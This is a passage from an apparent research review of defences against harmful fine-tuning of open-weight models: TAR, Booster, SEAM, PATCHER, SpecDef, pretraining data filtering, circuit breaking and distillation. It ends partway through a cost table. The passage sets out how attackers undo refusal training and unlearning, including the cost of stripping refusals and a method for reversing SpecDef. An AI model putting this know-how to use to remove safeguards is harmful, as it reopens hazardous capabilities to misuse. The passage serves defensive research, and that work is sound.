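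The lower harmfulness score may therefore be partly due to the loss of ability, because StrongREJECT gives fewer points to vague or unconvincing answers. TamperBench's limit on lost ability doesn't correct for this, because it compares each tampered model with the same model before tampering. A tampered TAR model needed to score only about 16% on MMLU-Pro to qualify, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

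Hossain and colleagues also applied TAR themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters. It lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B.

TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had made only modest claims about refusals. They fine-tuned several models on harmful conversations and then tried to jailbreak them. The attempts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 72.5% of the time against the original. Before fine-tuning, however, the TAR version had been easier to jailbreak (31.4% against 14.7%). Jailbreaks also succeeded 74.5% of the time against a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning. This is a second negative result for RepNoise, although it comes from the developers of a rival method.

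### The revised claims

TAR's developers responded to the criticism by changing both the model and the paper. They cleaned the data, fixed the seeds and repeated each attack three times. In the 2025 version, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, down from thousands in the 2024 version. The revised claim still does not cover LoRA in practice, but otherwise it fits the evidence better.

Within that narrower range, TAR did make attacks less effective on average. In the 2025 tests on biology, accuracy after 500 steps averaged 35.2% for TAR and 64.9% for RMU. An attacker who did not know about the defence and used common settings would often have ended up with a ruined model. TAR also withstood one realistic case of harmless fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the protected model on economics texts, its accuracy on economics rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous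 biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

Developers can sometimes patch a known weakness by simulating the attack during training. A combination of retain-set and forget-set training raised an early version of TAR's biology accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attack to the inner loop, accuracy after the attack was 29.7%. Simulating longer attacks also made the disruption last longer. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that the same approach could fix the remaining weaknesses, including vulnerability to LoRA. However, developers must anticipate each attack before they release the model.

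In TamperBench, TAR's protection depended heavily on the attacker's effort. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of another implementation of TAR and tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, the defended model scored 0.22, compared with 0.39 without the defence. Under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, the defended model still scored at least 0.82.

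Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may be useful against accidental damage or limited attacks, provided developers specify exactly which attacks the defences are meant to resist. They compare this with the rating of burglary-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it may not withstand other tools or a longer attempt. A similar rating for language models might currently cover only several hundred fine-tuning steps. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, the best tampering defences have lasted only that long in tests by other researchers, though developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps.

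## Later tamper-resistance methods

TAR simulates short attacks during training, and the resulting protection lasted a few hundred fine-tuning steps at best. Researchers have since tried to make each harmful training step achieve less, to make harmful training ruin the model, to simulate longer attacks, and to reshape the weights so that almost any training fails.

### Booster

Fine-tuning on harmful examples works because each step makes the model better at predicting harmful answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, train the model so that such a step achieves less. Their method minimises

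f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − αg/‖g‖)]

where w is the model's weights, f is the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, h is the loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and g is the gradient of h. The bracket is the improvement that an attacker would get from one step of length α, and λ sets how heavily training penalises it. For a small step the bracket is roughly α‖g‖, so Booster mainly shrinks the harmful gradient, as one term of meta-unlearning does for image models. Each update needs three gradient calculations instead of one, which raised training time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours.

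Huang and colleagues designed Booster for companies that fine-tune a hosted model on customers' data. The customer supplies the examples but the company chooses the training settings, so a malicious customer is a weaker attacker than someone who has downloaded the weights. In the main test, they trained a LoRA adapter on Llama-2-7B for about 2,000 steps. Of the 1,000 training examples, 10% were harmful and the rest were sentences to classify as positive or negative. Afterwards, the model with Booster gave harmful answers to 8.3% of test requests, compared with 33.7% for the model with ordinary refusal training.

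Larger attacks weakened this protection. With 20% harmful examples, the rates were 25.5% and 61.7%. When the harmful share stayed at 10% but the attack used 2,500 examples, they were 50.9% and 75.3%. Booster also hardly helped when the harmless examples were general instructions (36.7% against 40.7%). Training it on 500 refusal examples instead of 5,000 raised the rate in the main test from 8.3% to 26.6%.

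### SEAM

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, take a different approach. Their method, SEAM, is meant to make harmful training destroy the model's general ability. It uses the loss

L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b) = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖‖g_b‖)

where g_a is the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, and SEAM pushes it down. An attacker's step of size η along −g_a changes the harmless loss by about −η(g_a · g_b). When the cosine is negative this change is positive, so harmful training damages the model, the same effect that meta-unlearning aims for in image models.

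The full objective is

L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd

L_ul makes harmful answers less likely at release, so an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more in the process. L_up is the ordinary loss on refusals, which also keeps the model stable. When Wang and colleagues left out L_up, the model's general ability fell close to random guessing. When they left out L_sd, attacks no longer damaged the model.

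The gradient of the cosine involves second derivatives, which require too much computation for a large model. SEAM estimates them by calculating each gradient at the current weights and again at slightly shifted weights, then dividing the difference by the size of the shift. This part of the method roughly triples SEAM's training time.

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps at five learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. In the version shown here, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with seven others. Harmfulness is an average classifier score, and general ability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

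| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, undefended | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 27.1% | 11.7% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5% | 1.5% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| Highest | 77.5% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 26.6% |

The higher rates made the model collapse, as intended. The result at the second rate is harder to interpret, because harmfulness fell below its pre-attack level (3.8%) while general ability hardly changed. The model may have lost the ability to write coherent answers, which multiple-choice tests can miss, as they did with TAR.

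The researchers count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% while general ability stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main comparison compromised a model, but by this rule the gentlest attack in the table narrowly succeeded.

SEAM also limited harmfulness when 20% of the examples in an otherwise ordinary dataset were harmful. Harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model, and the model kept its general abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks worked about as well as before. Wang and colleagues have not tested very large models, and they call for research on attacks that teach one harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.

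In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) bypassed SEAM and TAR without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar weakness in a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard and recommends testing several kinds of tampering before release.

### Seven defences in TamperBench

TamperBench does not include SEAM, but it covers Booster and SDD, which is related to SEAM and is meant to make a model's answers worse as harmful training proceeds. (This SDD is not the image-erasure method of the same name.) Hossain and colleagues applied these two and five other defences to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings from each defence's original paper, and ran their full set of attacks on the 21 resulting models.

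The defenses Booster, SDD, CRL and RSN-Tune made almost no difference. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's. CTRL and T-Vaccine seriously damaged the Llama models, cutting MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, about chance level, but the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

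CRL's developers had released their own defended model, which gave some protection against accidents. It averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but both averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks.

Settings that suit one model may not suit another, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned Booster and a variant of TAR for each of the three models. Under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every version, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82. But they had chosen the settings to resist a weaker attack, so other settings might resist the full-strength one better.

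### Simulating longer attacks

TAR simulates a new attack before every update, which makes long simulations expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each simulated attack many times. PATCHER first fine-tunes the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then goes back to the weights from before the attack and trains for 1,000 steps to minimise

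αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ)

where θ is the weights, L is the loss on refusals and α is 0.5. The model therefore learns to refuse both with and without the attacker's change. Fifteen rounds need 4,500 steps of simulated attack for 15,000 updates. The biology version of TAR needed 48,000 for only 750.

Like TAR, PATCHER treats the attacker's change as fixed, which makes the training gradient inexact. If the real attack lasts T steps and the simulated one S steps, the relative error is at most about

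η[M₋T + M₊G(T − S)]

Here η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ bound how quickly the gradients of the harmful and refusal losses can change, and G bounds the ratio of their sizes. A longer simulation shrinks the second part but not the first. Reusing δ adds an error proportional to η². The proof applies only if the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 math word problems. They repeated the test with harmful examples from two other collections. The table shows how often the model complied with a standard set of harmful requests, averaged over five seeds.

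| Defence | Same collection as in the defence's training | Second collection | Third collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

The paper's headline reduction of 67.5% is relative, from 56.0% to 18.2%. The attack in that test also used the same learning rate and batch size as the simulated attack. With the third collection, PATCHER was barely better than ordinary refusal training, although it did somewhat better on two other sets of requests.

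Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but adding more steps helped little. The researchers suspect that real and simulated attacks diverge when they use different data. Casper and colleagues point out that each defence of this kind trains against only a narrow class of attacks, and they suggest using more varied attacks. For ResAlign in image models, varying the simulated data helped more than improving the gradient.

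PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, compared with one hour for ordinary refusal training. A parallel version took 1.55 hours but needed more than twice as much total memory. PATCHER does not seem to have been independently re-tested yet. PATCHER's own comparison with other methods is a useful outside test of Booster and, like TamperBench, found that Booster does little against a strong attack. TAR's very poor result is less reliable because it comes from a rival team's use of TAR on a small model.

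### Spectral deformation

RepNoise's first author, Domenic Rosati, has also worked on locking a model against all further training. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues) compares such a lock to digital rights management, the technical protection that publishers put on films and music. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called SpecDef and proves how an attacker can undo it.

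SpecDef exploits the way training depends on curvature, meaning how sharply the gradient changes as the weights move. If L is the greatest curvature, the learning rate has to be around 1/L or lower, or the steps overshoot. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within ε of the minimum after about

√(2Ld²/ε) − 1

steps, where d is the distance to the minimum. A hundredfold increase in L therefore means about ten times as many steps. At high enough curvature, training stops working altogether. Any learning rate low enough to be stable makes changes too small to have an effect, and any higher rate wrecks the model.

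To raise the curvature without changing the model's answers, SpecDef factors a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The entries of Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly W stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of them by a constant α, which gives a new matrix Σ̃, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

(UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ)(UΣ̃Vᵀ) = UΣVᵀ = W

For example, the function y = x is the same as y = cwx with w = 10,000 and c = 0.0001. But adding 0.0001 to c doubles the output, so a training step that was harmless before now has a huge effect.

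Rosati and colleagues changed 25 singular values in each of five layers. This moved scores on standard tests by at most one percentage point. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b takes under 15 seconds.

They then compared SpecDef with ten earlier methods by training Llama-3.1-8B models on hazardous biology at five learning rates. The table gives results for some of these methods at the highest rate. ELM is another unlearning method, which they applied to the model before adding SpecDef.

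| Model | WMDP biology accuracy before the attack | Average steps to exceed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef (α = 10,000) | 20.4% | Collapsed within 10 steps |

These results fit the conclusion of Casper and colleagues that attackers can undo such methods within dozens of steps. The learning rate matters a great deal, however, and at the lowest rate TAR still scored only 30.7% after 510 steps. The 60% target is higher than the undefended model's starting score, so part of each rise is probably new learning.

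SpecDef can speed up the fine-tuning it is meant to prevent if α is too small. When Rosati and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b with LoRA at the lowest of three learning rates, the unprotected model needed 580 steps to reach a target score of 60%. With α = 1,000, the average score was 67% after 16 steps, although at least one run became unstable. With α = 10,000, every run collapsed. Higher curvature makes the gradients larger, which speeds up training until it breaks down.

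They also tested SpecDef on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD had erased nudity. Before any further training, 32 of 205 test images contained nudity. After LoRA training on sexual images, the count rose to 119 without SpecDef and fell to zero with it. The drop below the starting count suggests that training broke the image generator.

### The limit on slowing an attacker down

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef has a weakness, since anyone who recognises the extra layer can multiply it back into the original one. Two theorems suggest that disguising the change would not be enough, even if a developer found a way to do it.

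The first theorem concerns changes that leave a model's outputs the same. It assumes a feed-forward network with bounded inputs, whose activation functions, along with their first two derivatives, do not greatly amplify small differences. In such a network, the only way to raise the curvature without limit is to change the weight matrices. The second theorem says what it takes to reverse this. If M is the largest singular value in a network with n weight matrices, adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers is enough to reduce it to

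M^(1/k)

without changing the outputs. Rosati and colleagues extend both results to common architectures, including transformers, under further technical conditions.

This favours the attacker. If M is a million, k = 3 reduces it to 100. If the defender raises M to a trillion, k = 6 reduces it to 100 again. The attacker only has to double k to offset a millionfold increase in M, and the attacker's work grows roughly in proportion to k.

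In a model with 360 million parameters, undoing SpecDef made the protected model about four times larger when α was 100,000 and about ten times larger when α was 10 million. At the higher value, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The same growth in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be a much bigger obstacle to attackers, except those with large computing budgets.

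Rosati and colleagues conclude that this attack works against any safeguard that relies on slowing harmful training, which goes beyond what the theorems prove. TAR and SEAM, for example, change the model's outputs, so the first theorem does not directly cover them. The broader conclusion also depends on less formal arguments that other ways of slowing training, such as starting the attacker in a bad local minimum or far from a good solution, are impractical. The conclusion does not apply to safeguards that remove the knowledge itself.

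### Who benefits from limited protection

Defences that fail against a determined attacker can still prevent accidents. Hossain and colleagues also tested Booster under the weak attack they had used on TAR (at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data). With tuned settings, Booster cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B, so a developer would have to check the effect on each model.

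This attack resembles what might happen at a small company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages and misses a few abusive ones. Businesses that offer fine-tuning as a service could also benefit from the protection, because they control how long training runs and can screen the data. But the protection makes the model less accurate for every user. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Booster lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 14 percentage points with its default settings and by 8 with tuned settings.

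Rosati and colleagues likewise recommend SpecDef for preventing accidents rather than stopping attackers. But it also blocks harmless training, so it is no use to a company that wants to adapt the model. It would suit a developer who wants people to run a model but not change it, though that developer would give up one of the main reasons for publishing weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions could block training only on chosen kinds of data. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) similarly aims to produce a model that keeps its normal abilities but cannot acquire one forbidden capability from later training data.

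For the most capable models, even this limited benefit is uncertain. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated these approaches at that scale, and the largest model in the SpecDef experiments had about 20 billion parameters. Rosati and colleagues expect that making attacks more expensive will deter only attackers with little skill or money. Even those attackers could download a copy that someone else has unlocked.

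## Keeping the knowledge out of training

The tamper-resistance methods described so far start from a model that already has the ability a developer wants to suppress. Data filtering acts earlier, before the model has learned anything. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, which makes it the natural stage to intervene.

### Filtering biology out of 550 billion tokens

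In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of this idea. They pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology in the training data.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. The researchers dropped any term that appeared too often in papers on ordinary biology. Documents that contain at least two of the terms, about 8% of web documents, go on to the second stage. This is a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text is to contain hazardous biology.

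The keyword list misses few hazardous documents but also flags many harmless ones, which the classifier is meant to keep in the training data. In one test, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share is probably even lower on the open web, where hazardous documents are much rarer than in the test set.

The filter that O'Brien and colleagues call strong uses only the keyword list. It removed 8.4% of documents from the 500 billion tokens of web text used in the main part of training, and 9.4% from the final 50 billion tokens, which included many scientific papers. The weak filter treats the web text the same way but adds the classifier for the final 50 billion tokens, where it removed only 5.0% of documents. The researchers made up for the removed text, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

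Running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About half of that went to generating artificial documents to train the classifier. A developer has to do this only once, so the percentage should be smaller for a larger model.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with the biology questions from WMDP, but a model can score 46% on these without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version that hides the options. The model rates each possible answer separately, and the highest-rated one counts as its choice. Guessing scores about 25% in both versions.

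| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages on all data | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They did somewhat better when the options were shown, so they had either kept some relevant knowledge or used other clues in the options. Their general knowledge hardly changed.

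The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of hazardous biology. The researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full WMDP test, and it scored 43% on the harder questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65%. The filtered models scored only 8 to 12 points below the unfiltered one, so a partial recovery would be hard to measure.

### Ten thousand steps of biology text

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on WMDP's collection of 24,453 papers. Two passes through the collection made a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They did this four times, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. The filtered models resisted this training better than models protected only by methods applied after pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement at more than tenfold, since earlier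 defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

They describe the filtered models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same 10,000 steps as the amount of training that restores the lost performance. Both descriptions could be right if accuracy climbs slowly and returns to the unfiltered model's level only near the end. Either way, the experiment measures how long it takes to teach the model something new, and 305 million tokens is only 0.06% of what the model saw in pre-training.

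The published accuracy curves average the four runs, so they don't show whether the adapters did better or worse than full fine-tuning. A similar average hid TAR's weakness to LoRA. Against filtering, adapters might instead do worse than full fine-tuning, because they would have to store new facts, whereas an adapter that removes refusals only has to uncover an existing ability. Thinking Machines found that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when there is more data than the adapter can hold. Separate curves would show whether filtering is especially durable against adapters.

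The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four runs, and a rough calculation agrees with them. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one full run needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹

operations. At 40% of its top speed, one chip would need about nine hours for that, and two chips would finish four such runs in about 18 hours.

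O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to create. However, that sum also paid for the test questions, and the papers in this experiment came from PubMed, a public database. Obtaining data would be a serious obstacle mainly for unpublished knowledge.

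The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by having a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixing these versions into the last part of training. This slowed relearning slightly on one of the two kinds of question, but often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

### Circuit breaking

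The main rival in these tests was circuit breaking, a method from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). It works on a finished model's internal activations. If h₀ is the original activation at some layer and h the new one, training keeps h close to h₀ on harmless text. On harmful text, it pushes

cos(h, h₀)

towards zero, which makes the new activation perpendicular to the old one. Later layers then receive a signal unrelated to the one they learned to use. RMU is similar but pushes every harmful text towards the same random vector.

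O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to six layers of the unfiltered model, using LoRA adapters. A second version added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted answers and trains the model to resist. Before any fine-tuning, both versions did about as well as filtering, scoring slightly lower on the hazardous questions when the options were shown and slightly higher when they were hidden.

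The methods differed when the researchers fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without the adversarial training, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. Since the articles taught the filtered models no hazardous biology, the other models' hazardous knowledge must have survived circuit breaking.

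This comparison is the best evidence for filtering. It includes a control that most unlearning studies lack, a model of the same size that never had the knowledge, and it doesn't depend on how many steps an attacker can run.

### Putting the missing information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. When the prompt included the abstract, which contained the answer, the filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking did not, because the method disrupts how a model processes such text, even when the text is in the prompt.

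The two defences therefore complement each other. Filtered models with circuit breaking better resisted prompts that contained example answers and direct manipulation of their activations. Combining the defences may also have made the models slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked, alone or combined.

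O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model might add little. That seems less reassuring if the model can combine many papers or explain them to a novice. The tests can't settle this because WMDP tests knowledge of facts related to hazardous biology, and none of these experiments measured whether a model could help someone carry out real laboratory work.

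### Tests on medical knowledge

Two groups have since tested filtering on smaller models, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They either removed whole documents or replaced only the medical words and phrases inside them with a placeholder, and compared the results.

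Removing tokens was much more effective than removing documents. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. For the largest models, this took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token removal. O'Brien and colleagues reported a far larger advantage for document filtering.

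Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated this kind of test in *DETER* and added their own method. DETER trains on filtered data, but after every 50 steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. This repeatedly makes the model worse at medicine while it learns everything else. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered one.

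| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 180,000 | 230,000 |
| DETER | 390,000 | 1,580,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest size, DETER lasted 20 times as long as document filtering alone. It did a little more damage to ordinary biology knowledge, and its lead over token filtering on medical exam questions disappeared by the end of a longer fine-tuning run.

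The figures for document filtering are far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test, but 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little to teach a model medicine. The medical test compares a filtered model after training on medical papers with an unfiltered model before any such training, so the filtered model can catch up partly by learning how journal articles are written. Fine-tuning both models on the same papers would be fairer. O'Brien and colleagues' result is better evidence about knowledge because they asked factual questions, where a familiar writing style helps much less.

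No comparable test exists for the largest language models. The nearest evidence comes from gpt-oss-120b, where OpenAI's partial filtering of biology text seems to have made little difference to the model's knowledge.

### Protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which are trained on sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

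Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins. The gap grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found for medical text. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then closed the gap at every size. Fine-tuning the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost under $80. It used at most about 0.4% as much computation as pre-training.

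Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone who has the relevant data, most of which is public. They updated all the weights and did not test adapters. They trained only one model of each kind and size, so chance differences between training runs could affect the comparisons.

The two studies have opposite results on whether larger models are harder to restore. The share of pre-training data needed for recovery rose with model size in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models but fell in Rathi and Radford's language models. One possible reason is that Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford used more data for larger models.

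### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering may work for facts but not for behaviour such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another research group, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers than the other, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers.

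They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A model doesn't need any particular document to learn to be rude or follow instructions. This explanation is plausible, but one pair of small models is weak evidence for it.

A developer who filters out a subject may still want the model to refuse questions about it, and the choice of filter can affect how well that refusal training works. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal learned this better than the unfiltered model, refusing about twice as many medical questions. The model trained with document filtering learned it badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

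### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering requires a developer to sort all the training data in advance and to retrain the model whenever the filter changes. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, propose a way to get a similar result from a finished model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues first apply ordinary unlearning to the teacher, then distil it into a student that starts from random weights. Knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but never appears in its outputs should not reach the student.

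The first experiment tested whether training a model to imitate one that lacks certain knowledge removes that knowledge. One model with 100 million parameters had learned English and Korean, and another only English. Fine-tuning made the bilingual model's outputs almost exactly match those of the English-only model, even on Korean text. When both were then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and was trained to match the same English-only outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Models that behave almost identically can therefore differ greatly in how much hidden knowledge they retain, as the wrapper hypothesis predicts.

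Distillation also helped when the teacher came from a real unlearning method. Lee and colleagues tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible. They used the language models and 300-million-parameter models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The distilled students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to models trained on filtered data. The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher had lost much of its addition and subtraction and could still do a little multiplication and division.

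Training a student from random weights costs about as much as repeating the pre-training. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which only partly damages the unlearned model before repairing it by distillation. The student starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α the amount of damage. A higher α removes more of the hidden knowledge but needs a longer repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

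The method did less well on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to remove WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Limited resources meant they could repair the model with only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original training data, which took about seven hours on one H200 chip. When they tested different amounts of damage, this repair was long enough only for the mildest.

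| Damage (α) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Lee and colleagues used α = 0.6 in the small models, but at that setting the larger model performed no better than chance. At 0.25, UNDO made unlearning more durable, but other methods achieved a similar balance between durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues expect a developer with the original data and more computing power to do better. Until someone tests this, the evidence that distillation can match filtering comes only from models of at most 300 million parameters.

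### Filtered image models

Stable Diffusion 2 would be an obvious image model to test, because its developer, Stability AI, filtered sexual images out of the training data. But there seems to be no published experiment comparing how quickly it and an unfiltered version of the same model learn to draw such images. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned version 2.1, but they were testing concepts they had erased after training.

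The closest documented case is *Opt-In Art*, where a model trained without paintings learned an artist's style through an adapter. Leaving out paintings gave little protection, perhaps because a style is easier to teach than biology. A few pictures can convey most of a style, whereas a field of science consists of thousands of separate facts.

The limited evidence from image models is consistent with the text results on protection against incidental recovery. It comes from Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of unlearned and retrained classifiers. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on an image generator.

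## What recovery costs and what protection costs

Undoing a safeguard takes computing time, training data and effort. The developer has already spent resources installing it, and it may make the model less capable for users. The table compares these figures for twelve cases, with a dash where a figure is missing.

| Safeguard and model | Data used to undo it | Steps | Computing cost | Result | General ability lost to the safeguard |
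|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | – | Under $0.20 | Answers rated most harmful: 1.8% → 88.8% | – |
| Refusal training, Llama 2-Chat 70B | – | – | Under $200, including data | Refusals: 95% → under 1% | – |
| Refusal training, Kimi K2.5 | – | – | About 10 hours, under $500 | Refusals: 100% → 5% | – |
| Concept erasure (ESD), Stable Diffusion 1.4 | A few pictures of each object | 500 | About 4 minutes on a consumer card | Recognisable objects: 0.5% → 47.0% | – |
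| Concept erasure (ResAlign), Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Harmless pictures | 200 | – | Nudity: 0.1% → 1.9–6.9% | Slightly lower image quality |
| Unlearning (RMU), Llama 3.1 8B | 50 forget-set documents | About 65 | – | Hazardous biology: 32.9% → 69.4% | 1 point of general knowledge |
| Unlearning (JensUn), Llama 3B | 400 questions on neighbouring topics | 600 | – | Forgotten facts: 1% → 3% | – |
| RepNoise, Llama-2-7b-Chat | 1,000 to 10,000 harmful examples | – | – | Best of five runs: about as harmful as the undefended model | 1 point of MMLU |
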